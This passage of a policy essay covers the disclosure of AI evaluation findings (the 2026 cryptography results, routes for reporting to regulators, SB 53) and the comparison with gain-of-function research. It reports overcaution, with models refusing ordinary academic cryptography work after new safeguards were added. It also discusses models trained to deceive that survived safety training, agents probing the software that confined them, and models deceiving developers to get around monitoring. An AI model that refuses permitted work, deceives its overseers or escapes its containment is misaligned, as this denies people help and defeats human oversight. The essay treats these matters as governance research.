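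When others are almost certain to rediscover a method, defenders have less time to prepare, which is a reason to warn them quickly. It does not justify publishing the method at once. Defenders need the method itself only if they cannot protect themselves without it.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank logins, private messages and state secrets from being read or forged. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic took three different approaches to disclosing its models' findings about cryptography.

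One approach was to publish immediately. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new way to attack a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither finding affected systems in use, so publication put few people at risk.

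In November Anthropic tried a short private review of new results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. On 16 November it sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break. Anthropic published the results two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), released the same day, explained that the new attack would take far more computation than existing attacks on the current US standards.

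The review did not prevent alarm. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how *Nature* speculated on 26 November about a devastating breakthrough, and how CIRG's new website, which promised a statement, fed the rumours. People took the existence of a review group as evidence of a catastrophe. A permanent group that also reported harmless results would attract less attention when it began a review.

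#### The December disclosures

Anthropic and OpenAI handled the next findings much more secretively, because these did affect systems in use. On 5 December, the companies announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing what unreleased models could do (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, so both companies advised everyone to switch to those, and brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027.

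The announcement gave defenders a way to protect their systems without giving attackers a method. A bank that adopts the new standards does not need to know which of its old algorithms is weak. If it could replace only some of its systems this year, though, it would need that information to choose which ones, and the announcement did not provide it.

The official warnings were hard to interpret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three US government bodies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A separate notice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, called them "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models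 Found Have Always* (2026). A weakness can be significant and still be too expensive for most attackers to use, but neither notice included the figures readers needed to judge whether that was true here.

| Question | What outsiders could learn by 8 December |
|---|---|
| Are the weaknesses real? | Two rival developers and the US government said so, and Britain's NCSC called the discovery new and valid, but nobody had published a proof |
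| What do they affect? | Some algorithms in current use, but not the US post-quantum standards |
| How soon could someone exploit them? | Officials saw no immediate and widespread threat but gave no estimate of the cost of an attack |
| Did both companies find the same weakness? | They worked separately, but did not say whether their findings matched |
| Did they warn people promptly? | They said that they reported the weaknesses promptly, but withheld the dates that would show it |

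The British confirmation is only partly independent. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC has cryptographic expertise and no model to sell, so its confirmation is more credible than a developer's. But anyone who distrusts intelligence agencies on encryption has no other evidence.

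#### The reported request for a pause

The government may have wanted to restrict the research itself as well as the results. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to stop this work. Any further work would go to a small team in close contact with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause and says it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI.

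The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepted the need for careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it. She argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. She discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

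The two companies' separate discoveries support her point about rediscovery, at least among developers with models of similar strength. Her argument is weaker when the concern is theft. If an adversary could steal a discovery it could not yet make itself, each new result stored at a poorly protected laboratory would add to the danger. A pause of a few weeks to improve security would reduce that danger, but a long one would leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that a rival might find.

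Companies can also restrict their models, not just the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that models had begun to refuse ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier, and warns that such limits could cripple independent research. If they did, fewer outsiders could check what the companies and the NSA found. Giving verified academic cryptographers access would avoid part of this loss, but someone would have to decide who qualifies.

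### Secrecy and weak tests

Secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating a test, and a developer can cite an information hazard to hide a poor test or an embarrassing result. McCaslin and colleagues found that developers' reports often leave out basic details of their methods, and noted cases where developers reported only tests run with safeguards on. They compare this with the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

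How much outsiders can verify depends on the result. In a blog post on the July findings, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that a complete attack such as the one on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. A developer could even keep the code secret and show that the attack works by forging a signature for a key that outsiders choose. This would reveal which algorithm is weak but not how to break it. For a method that only makes an attack somewhat faster, outsiders need a formal proof and an expert who can confirm that it proves the right thing. The December findings may be of the second kind, since VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

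The usual solution for results that the public cannot check is to have trusted reviewers examine them. CIRG's work in November suggests that experts can do this quickly, and it gives evaluators a way to share sensitive findings selectively, which nobody had ready for the H5N1 papers. But reviewers may lose their freedom to criticise. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who knew about the December findings had sworn secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. The public then hears little from the people best able to correct a misleading claim. An agreement with reviewers should let them say publicly, without technical details, that the evidence is weak or that they disagree with the official account.

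Dated disclosure counters the temptation to keep a result secret indefinitely. The evaluator sets a date for releasing the full result, and anyone who wants to postpone it must give written reasons to a reviewer. The evaluator can also publish a hash of the complete report on the day it is finished, adding a long random string before hashing so that nobody can use the hash to test guesses about the contents. When the report comes out, readers can confirm that it is the original. Anthropic and OpenAI could have used this to record what they knew by a certain day without revealing it. Release dates need some flexibility, because a code-breaking method may stay dangerous after most systems have switched to new cryptography. The switch does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

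CIRG also asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each. Publishing failed attempts helps attackers a little, by showing them which approaches to skip, but it also helps defenders choose what to rely on and makes selective reporting harder to hide. If a developer publishes the details of every test its model fails and cites information hazards only for those it passes, a reviewer should ask to see the redacted details.

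## Reporting results to a regulator instead of the developer

An outside evaluator usually reports to the developer, which agreed to the test and can change the model. Sharkey and colleagues wanted evaluators to be allowed to take their results to a regulator without always having to tell the developer. Evaluators would not have to report to a regulator, and those who did could also tell the developer.

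### Who hears first

A rule based on this idea could take four forms:

- Regulator only: the developer learns nothing unless officials decide to tell it.
- Regulator first: officials receive the results, and the developer receives them after a fixed delay.
- Both at once: the evaluator sends the results to the regulator and the developer on the same day.
- Developer first: the developer receives the results and must pass them on to the regulator by a deadline.

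Sharkey and colleagues come closest to supporting regulator-only reporting, but they do not make it compulsory. Other proposals keep the developer informed. Under a 2024 scheme for coordinated disclosure, evaluators would tell both the developer and a central office, ideally in government. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to report worrying results to other developers, outside bodies or regulators. California already requires developers to report some incidents.

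A strict rule of reporting only to the regulator would also be hard to maintain. Developers usually run the model on their own servers, where they can log the evaluator's prompts and the model's answers. To prevent logging, the evaluator would need a copy of the model on computers that the developer cannot monitor, which would give thieves another target. Even without logs, a developer will guess that a test found something if officials block a release. Officials could therefore hide the evaluator's method from the developer for much longer than the evaluator's conclusion.

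### Reasons to leave the developer out

Detailed results can help a developer make its model more capable. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model fails after seven steps of a ten-step network attack because it loses track of the passwords it has stolen, but finishes the attack when given a simple note-taking tool. The developer's safety staff learn how dangerous the model is, and its product staff also learn how to build a better agent. This risk arises only when the evaluator has found something the developer's own testers would have missed. It is also a reason to withhold the method (here, the note-taking tool) and tell the developer only that the model can complete the attack.

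An evaluator that tests several companies' models also knows which company is ahead. It should not give one company's results to another, so a comparison of the models might go only to the regulator. But each company could still receive its own model's results.

A developer may also withhold a result that would delay a profitable release. OpenAI emailed the Australian government about the Medicare breach almost a month after documenting it. Sending results directly to the regulator makes them much harder to withhold, whether or not the developer also gets a copy. Officials have a good reason to hear before the developer only if they suspect it of hiding something, because an early warning would give the developer time to change its records.

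### Information and racing

Rivals may respond to a dangerous finding by racing harder. Shevlane and colleagues cited a mathematical model by Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues as evidence for this concern, but the model supports only part of it.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, imagine two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a fixed research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s. The first state wins with probability

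e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. The winner then uses the technology. It succeeds with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The loser of a race that ends in success receives 1 − η, where η measures how much it minds losing.

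For example, suppose two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.9 and η is 1, so losing is as bad as a disaster. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.45. If one state cuts its safety to 0.7, it gains a lead of 0.2. With m = 1, this raises its chance of winning to only 55% and lowers its expected payoff to 0.38. With m = 20, it wins 98% of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.69, but the risk of disaster also rises, from 10% to about 30%.

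Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. In their model, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information usually makes the race safer.

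The model only loosely represents AI companies. It has two competitors, a single prize and capabilities that do not change during the race, and neither competitor can report privately to a regulator. It helps in deciding whether a regulator should publish results or pass them to rivals, but it provides no reason to withhold a developer's own results from that developer.

#### A confidential channel

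*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a situation closer to an AI evaluation, in which a laboratory has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it also gives a rival evidence that the laboratory has made progress, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. In the model, the most advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if the rival speeds up.

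The rival anticipates this silence. If it sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories might keep quiet that most warnings would come from less advanced ones, which aren't worth speeding up to catch. Under a wide range of conditions, the rival therefore speeds up after only some warnings.

Ding then adds a confidential channel that the rival cannot see. It reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, but still improves the outcome in a numerical example.

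| Outcome in Ding's example | Public warnings only | Confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger they have found | 18% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report one | 28% | 33% |
| Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | 61% | 8% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, compared with no warnings | −0.02 percentage points | −0.16 percentage points |

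Ding chose these numbers for illustration, and they depend on the channel never leaking. In the same example, rewarding public warnings can also backfire. When Ding increases the reward enough, more laboratories issue warnings, but the rival speeds up after each one, and an accident becomes more likely than with no warnings.

Ding's model supports keeping reports from rivals. It is little help in judging whether to bypass the developer, because in the model, the laboratory that finds the danger also decides whether to report it. It also casts doubt on the suggestion by Shevlane and colleagues that developers tell one another only when an AI model passes a dangerous threshold. Even a warning without scores can prompt a rival in Ding's model to speed up.

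Shevlane and colleagues suggested that regulators might keep lists of high-risk or banned training methods and update them after a serious report. Other developers would then learn which method to avoid, but not which company had used it or how capable its model was.

### Coordinated disclosure

The most detailed plan for a shared channel is the coordinated disclosure scheme of June 2024, which a group of policy researchers designed after interviewing 66 experts. They adapted it from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw often tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. It would work as follows:

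1. Someone finds evidence of a dangerous capability. This could be a developer's employee, a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports it to the developer and to a "coordinator", an office that collects such reports.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and sends it to the government agency responsible for that kind of risk.
4. The agency checks the evidence and shares it with a working group of other agencies, companies and specialists. The most severe threats go to the National Security Council, which advises the president.
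5. Those who can reduce the danger act before the capability becomes public knowledge. The developer might restrict the model, for example, while companies that make DNA to order improve their screening of customers' requests.

The researchers estimated that the coordinator would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. The $8 million is most of what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation will receive this year for all its work. The researchers wanted Congress to create the office and require some reporting, but their plan is not binding.

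### California's reporting law

According to CalMatters (2025), California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of the emergency office.

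These deadlines apply to only four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

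The last category excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. The list also omits dangerous capabilities that an evaluator finds, so if a model gave expert help with a biological weapon in a test, the developer would not have to report it within 15 days. The California Legislature wrote that incident reports would help the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge, but its definition mostly covers incidents in which someone has already been hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have qualified either, since nobody was injured and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe.

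The state may learn about a dangerous capability in other ways. Large developers must send the emergency office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. If a developer finds a capability just after sending a summary, the state might not learn about it for three months. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, though they may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

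An outside evaluator can contact the state of California without going through the developer. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. The office must review developers' reports, but under the law it only "may" review those from the public, so evaluators have no guarantee that anyone will read what they send. The portal is also not meant for reporting capabilities that have caused no incident.

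In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to implement California's SB 53. It explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices while giving officials ways to check their claims. California's early choices, including how it sorts incoming information about incidents, will shape its oversight for years. The report concludes that the state still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so a narrow definition of an incident could spread to other states.

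### Australia and the safety institutes

Australia may adopt a broader duty. PM&C, the prime minister's department, recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety problems, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". This could cover a model that attacked a real system during a test without injuring anyone. The arrangement would still be developer-first if the duty fell on AI companies.

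The strength of the government's commitment is less clear. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the government accepted all the recommendations in November, but that the review created no new duty and set no start date. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Australia will create an AI safety regulator and require companies to report hacks. That requirement may cover dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, depending on its details.

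A finding may also concern people in several countries. The American and British AI safety institutes agreed in 2024 to work together on evaluations, but it was unclear at the time what information they could legally exchange. Governments also share findings through other channels, as when Britain's cyber security agency learned of the December cryptography findings from its American partner. A developer may hesitate to report to one government if it doesn't know which other governments will receive the information, so an agreement between institutes should specify who may pass a report on and whether the original sender must consent.

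### Objections and replies

#### Only the developer can fix the model quickly

A strong objection to reporting results only to a regulator is that the regulator can order a developer to delay a release but cannot retrain the model or add a filter. If the developer's staff already use the model, not telling the developer also prolongs the danger inside the company. Giving the developer the results but withholding the elicitation method delays a fix less, though a filter built without examples of the dangerous prompts may miss some of them.

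Some dangers need a response from someone other than the AI developer. If a model finds a flaw in hospital software, the software's maker can remove the flaw for everyone, whereas the AI developer can only stop its own model from exploiting it. The AI developer may have little reason to contact the maker if the maker is not its customer, but a regulator can make sure that someone does.

#### The developer controls access

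Outside evaluators depend on developers for access, so an evaluator that reports to a regulator against the developer's wishes may lose future work. It may also break a confidentiality agreement. A right to report is therefore of little use unless the law also overrides contracts that forbid reporting and prevents the developer from retaliating.

Under SB 53, a developer may not stop employees who assess catastrophic risks from telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from such a risk. CalMatters describes these protections as covering employees, so they may not cover outside evaluators. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the penalty for violating them, which is $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the law. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the law's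 threshold for a large developer, could easily afford the smaller fine.

A company could still stop working with an evaluator and give another reason. Compulsory testing would help, particularly if the regulator chose the evaluator. Under a voluntary system, developers can avoid evaluators who insist on reporting to officials.

#### Regulators may be weak or leak

LawAI argues that California's emergency office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. Both also need specialist help to understand reports about AI. If an evaluator reported a dangerous model only to such an office, the report might sit unread while the company prepared to release the model. The emergency office is gaining some expertise, since someone who helped write the Carnegie report now works there.

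A regulator that receives every company's results would also be an attractive target for spies. Developers consulted about the coordinated disclosure scheme said they feared leaks of trade secrets, so under the scheme the coordinator would collect only what it needs to decide where to send a report. For instance, it might receive a description of the danger and the evaluator's contact details, while the evaluator kept the prompts until a specialist agency asked for them. This reduces the damage from a leak but also makes it harder for the coordinator to spot an exaggerated report.

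California limits access to reports about internal use to officials who need to know, and exempts incident reports from its public records law. These rules protect the reports better from journalists and competitors, who might file records requests, than from hackers.

#### A security agency may want the capability

A model that can break into foreign computers is a danger to one part of government and useful to another. An intelligence agency that learned of the capability first might delay a fix so that it could use the flaws itself, or ask the developer for private access to the model. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their cryptography findings before telling the public, and outsiders cannot check how officials used that time.

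Sending reports to a civilian office reduces this risk but does not remove it. California's emergency office may pass incident reports to the federal government, although it must "strongly consider" the risks to public safety and national security before doing so. A firmer safeguard would be to set a deadline for warning those who can fix the problem, and to let officials extend that deadline only with written reasons and the approval of a judge or another independent body. Giving the developer the results at the same time as the regulator would also make it harder for an agency to keep the finding to itself.

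### One finding under the four designs

Suppose an outside evaluator is testing a model that the developer plans to release in ten days. The evaluator discovers that the model, when given a particular set of tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in software that controls water-treatment plants. The regulator needs five days to confirm a report and contact the software's maker, which then needs 30 days to fix the flaws. Once the developer knows the method, it can build a filter in three days. Under the developer-first design, the developer has 15 days to inform the regulator, the same period SB 53 allows for incidents.

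| Design | What the developer learns | What the regulator learns | When the software's maker learns | Situation on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator only | An order to delay the release on day 5, without the method | Everything on day 0 | Day 5 | No release, and no reliable filter |
| Regulator first, with a five-day delay | The finding and the method on day 5 | Everything on day 0 | Day 5 | The filter has been ready since day 8, and the regulator can still delay the release |
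| Both at once | The finding and the method on day 0 | Everything on day 0 | Day 5, or earlier if the developer tells it | The filter has been ready since day 3, and the regulator can still delay the release |
| Developer first | The finding and the method on day 0 | The developer's report, as late as day 15 | Day 0 if the developer tells it, but possibly day 20 | The developer may release the model before the regulator knows |

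The developer-first design fails here because the reporting deadline falls after the release. A better rule would require the developer to report within a day and always before release. The regulator would learn about the danger almost as early as it would from the evaluator, but would still depend on the developer's description. If the evaluator also sent the regulator a report, officials could compare the two accounts and settle any disagreement about how serious the danger was.

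In the example, telling the regulator first adds a five-day delay compared with telling both at once. That may be acceptable if access to the model is tightly restricted, but not if thousands of the developer's employees are using it. In either case, releasing the model immediately with a filter would not be safe, because someone might bypass the filter before the water companies install the fix. The regulator might reasonably delay the release until at least day 35, when the software's maker finishes its work.

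Rivals do not receive a report under any of the four designs, but they may still notice that an announced release has been delayed. A delay would reveal less if regulators gave every advanced model a review period of the same length, long enough for developers to fix most problems.

The best general rule is for the evaluator to tell the regulator and the developer at the same time, with two exceptions. A comparison of several companies' models should go only to the regulator, and evidence that a developer has concealed a danger should go to the regulator first. The evaluator can withhold a method from the developer if the method would do more to improve the model than to help fix the problem. The evaluator should settle these terms in its contract before testing begins, because a developer that has just learned of a damaging result has much less reason to agree to them.

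## Where the comparison with gain-of-function research holds and where it fails

Many proposals for governing dangerous AI evaluations borrow from the oversight of pathogen research. How well those rules fit depends on what the AI researchers are doing. Shevlane and colleagues limited the comparison to original work that produces a dangerous capability, while Sharkey and colleagues extended it to dangerous capability evaluations in general. Three kinds of work need separate answers:

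- measuring a finished model with its usual safeguards;
- removing a model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them;
- training a model to be dangerous or deceptive in order to study it.

| Feature | Gain-of-function research on pathogens | Measuring a finished model | Removing safeguards to measure it | Training a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work create the hazard? | Yes, and the pathogen might never have arisen otherwise | No, the model already has the ability | Partly: the ability exists, but an unprotected version may not | Yes |
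| Can it spread after an accident? | Yes, from host to host | Only if the model can copy itself, though an agent can attack many systems | The same, with fewer limits on what the agent attempts | The same, and thieves could pass on the weights |
| Can anyone recall it? | No, once it is spreading | Yes, if the developer hosts the model | Yes, if the developer hosts the model | Only until the weights leak |
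| Who can do the work? | Trained staff in specialised laboratories | Anyone with access to the model | Chosen evaluators, or anyone if the weights are public | The developer, or many people if the weights are public |
| Can a laboratory contain it? | Mostly, though staff can carry an infection out | Yes, if the test needs no internet | Yes, but isolation can make the test less realistic | Yes, for most experiments |
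| How fast does the risk change? | Usually over years | Within months, as new models arrive | Within months, and whenever someone finds a better elicitation method | Within months, as the underlying models improve |
| Who pays? | Mostly government, in the US | Mostly developers | Developers and governments | Developers, universities and charities |
| Is there a defence? | Sometimes a vaccine or treatment | Filters, or a delayed release | The same, plus repairs to any software flaws found | Uncertain for deception |

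### Would the danger exist anyway?

Critics of gain-of-function research worried that an experiment could accidentally start the kind of pandemic it was meant to help prevent, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. The pathogen might never exist if nobody made it, but a finished AI model already has its abilities, so cancelling the test leaves the danger in place and undetected.

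One commenter in an online discussion of AI safety illustrated the difference with a thought experiment. If large companies were already creating deadly pathogens and putting them in the water supply, it would make sense for scientists to make similar ones to look for countermeasures.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this point. Let c be the chance that a danger will appear without the experiment, and d the chance that the experiment's results would then prevent the harm. Let a be the chance that an accident releases a danger that would not otherwise have appeared. If the harm is equally bad either way, the experiment reduces expected harm when

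c × d > (1 − c) × a

Suppose d is 10% and a is 1%. If c, the chance of the virus arising in nature, is 1%, the experiment has a 0.1% chance of preventing the disaster and about a 1% chance of causing it. If c is 50%, the experiment has a 5% chance of preventing the disaster and a 0.5% chance of causing it, so it is clearly worthwhile. The two chances are equal when c is about 9%. For a finished model, c is 100%, so the right-hand side, (1 − c)a, is zero.

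These numbers are invented. Scientists who defend pathogen research would choose a high value for c because viruses mutate constantly in nature. The formula also leaves out any harm an agent does during a test. Evaluators of finished models still need containment and monitoring, but they have much less reason than virologists to ask whether the work should happen at all.

Removing safeguards is harder to classify. For a model that anyone can download, c is close to 100%, but the unprotected version of a closely guarded model may exist only because of the evaluation. The same procedure can therefore call for a light review for one model and a strict review for another.

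### Spread, recall and containment

An escaped virus can reproduce without human help. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. In the July accidents, OpenAI and AISI could stop their agents by ending the runs, although the agents had left behind accounts, messages and stolen data. The comparison would be much closer if a model could copy itself to other computers.

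Stolen model weights are like an escaped virus in that nobody can recall them. They may be even easier to spread deliberately, because copying a file takes no special skill, whereas making a virus from its published genetic sequence takes materials and laboratory experience. If researchers have trained a model to be dangerous, protecting its weights from theft therefore matters as much as containing it.

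Evaluators can isolate a computer more completely than virologists can isolate a laboratory, because people have to enter the laboratory and may carry an infection home. But unlike a virus, a model that is good at hacking may search for flaws in the software that confines it, as OpenAI's models did.

Some AI evaluations may also require real biological experiments. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues explain in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that researchers may have to make and test a new protein or genetic sequence to find out whether an AI's design works. This carries a risk of accidents, so the US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which would measure a dangerous ability through a safer task.

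It is not always clear whether researchers have crossed this line. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, criticised a preprint from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that described a protocol for testing AI-designed DNA in a living host. The preprint included no data from such an experiment, and the newsletter's writer could not tell whether the researchers had run one. An evaluation that includes laboratory work needs ordinary biosafety review as well as any review of the AI model.

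### Models trained to deceive

The comparison is strongest when researchers deliberately make a model that would not otherwise exist. They have a good reason to do so. *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* raises the question of how anyone can test a tool for detecting dangerous behaviour without a model that behaves dangerously.

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research programme proposed in 2023 by a team at Anthropic, takes its name from the simple species, such as the fruit fly, that biologists study to learn about others. The team planned to produce the elements of an AI takeover separately, including a harmful goal, deception and the ability to recognise a test, and then combine them in one demonstration. Researchers would first train or prompt a model to misbehave, then give it less and less help to see how easily the behaviour arose in ordinary training.

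The team acknowledged that this meant building models "more dangerous than what would otherwise exist", but offered several reassurances. The best models of the time still failed tests of whether they could copy themselves. The researchers would fine-tune existing models instead of building new ones, and they would not release the results. Starting early would also let them use the smallest models that could show each kind of failure.

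The reassurance about models' ability no longer holds for the strongest ones, which attacked real organisations in 2026. Keeping a model private also protects less than it seemed to, since a research model that OpenAI never intended to release took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The advice to use small models is still sound. Researchers can train a weak model to fool a weak overseer with very little risk to anyone else, although the results may not apply to stronger models.

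Such work can reveal that a supposed defence fails. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively when a particular trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), every method failed, and one taught the models to hide the behaviour better. Starace and colleagues infer that unplanned deception would be even harder to remove. That may be true if nobody knows the deception is there, but behaviour that researchers deliberately built to last could also be harder to remove than behaviour that arises by accident.

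#### Deception Research Levels

Starace and colleagues propose four Deception Research Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level adds safeguards to those of the level below.

| Level | Typical research | Main added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deception within a game or laboratory demonstration, with negligible harm | Ethics approval and documentation |
| 2 | Deception that could cause recoverable harm in a limited setting | Isolated code, access logs and limits on published detail |
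| 3 | Deception that could cause significant or lasting harm | Methods of detection and mitigation, automatic stopping rules and outside review before publication |
| 4 | Deception designed to evade detection or able to cause irreversible harm | Notification of a regulator, third-party security audits and access only for vetted staff |

Researchers would score a project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions: how many ethical principles misuse could violate, how severe the harm could be, how reversible it would be, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. The highest of the five scores sets the project's level, whatever the researchers intend. The study by Hubinger and colleagues scored 2 for severity but 3 for reversibility and scale, which put it at level 3.

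The requirement to develop a means of detection is the scheme's most useful departure from biosafety levels, which concern containment. This requirement could also block valuable research, because a team may need to study a deceptive model for months before it can build a detector.

The scoring has weaknesses. None of the five dimensions directly measures how capable the model is, even though the same deceptive behaviour is much more dangerous in a model that can hack. The severity score reflects the worst case, regardless of its likelihood. When scoring borderline projects, the researchers also found themselves considering whether the deception would work in realistic conditions, a criterion they had not written down, so other reviewers might reach different results.

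The scheme is only a proposal. The European Union's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that manipulate people through deception and cause significant harm, but it exempts research and development done before a system reaches the market. According to Starace and colleagues, no established framework governs this research.

### Who makes the comparison, and why

Some researchers compare AI as a whole with biology. US policy defines dual-use research of concern as life-science research that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" (quoted in Pannu and colleagues). One proposal rewrites the policy's seven categories of worrying experiments for generative AI and would treat work on powerful language models as dual-use research of concern. Its supporters would start with requirements to test models and publish the results, rather than a ban on the work. They therefore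 treat evaluation as a safeguard and say little about the risk from the tests themselves.

Pannu and colleagues apply the idea more narrowly, to AI models trained on biological data. They would prioritize abilities that could help cause a pandemic in people, animals or plants. They also prefer to define the danger by what a model can do, such as designing a virus that evades immunity, rather than by a list of pathogens. A list is easy to follow but may omit a new threat built from parts of several organisms.

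In *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asks Congress to extend federal oversight of dual-use research to work done only on computers and to the private sector. It wants narrow legislation aimed at accidents or attacks that could cause mass casualties worldwide. The US policy of July 2026 mostly exempts computer-only work. *Five Things* criticises this exemption because other countries could use the resulting designs in their own experiments. Ending the exemption would cover research that creates dangerous biological models, but it could also delay tests meant to find out whether a model is dangerous. Congress could avoid that delay by giving evaluations a faster review.

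Forum arguments mostly concern whether an experiment adds any danger. One commenter compared risky AI research to gain-of-function work and opposed publishing anything that might help such research before a defence exists. In a separate discussion, someone objected that advocates of building misaligned models for study were using the same arguments as defenders of gain-of-function research. A commenter replied that many experiments with weak models add almost no risk. The commenter accepted that fine-tuning a model to see how close it is to dangerous abilities carries real risks, but said it could help avoid a world in which nobody had checked whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe. The objection therefore has more force against making strong models dangerous than against building small deceptive models in a laboratory.

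#### The political use of the analogy

Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, used the analogy in *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (Washington Examiner, August 2026) to argue for controls on AI development. He described the recent accidents as AI's version of "lab leaks". He wanted compulsory incident reporting, more attention to models that companies use only internally, and a way to "pace" development, but he opposed a ban like the one on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

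In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) used the comparison to criticize AI companies. She retold their accidents as a series of virus leaks and imagined the public demanding outside oversight. She pointed out that virology already has rules at several levels of government, while AI companies largely regulate themselves. She has a fair point about outside oversight, but her satire exaggerates the similarity of the accidents, since a leaked virus could keep spreading after its laboratory closed. Others, most obviously critics of the H5N1 experiments, also dispute her claim that virologists do not take catastrophic risks.

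In *Regulate or die!* (2026), the medical historian Mark Honigsbaum also saw similarities between warnings about AI and the gain-of-function debate, but asked whether the predictions of doom were overblown.

Comparing AI development with gain-of-function research does not justify the same restrictions on evaluations, because developers create new abilities while evaluators usually measure them. If a government banned hazardous evaluations but let development continue, companies would go on building dangerous models and know less about them.

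### Lessons from pathogen oversight
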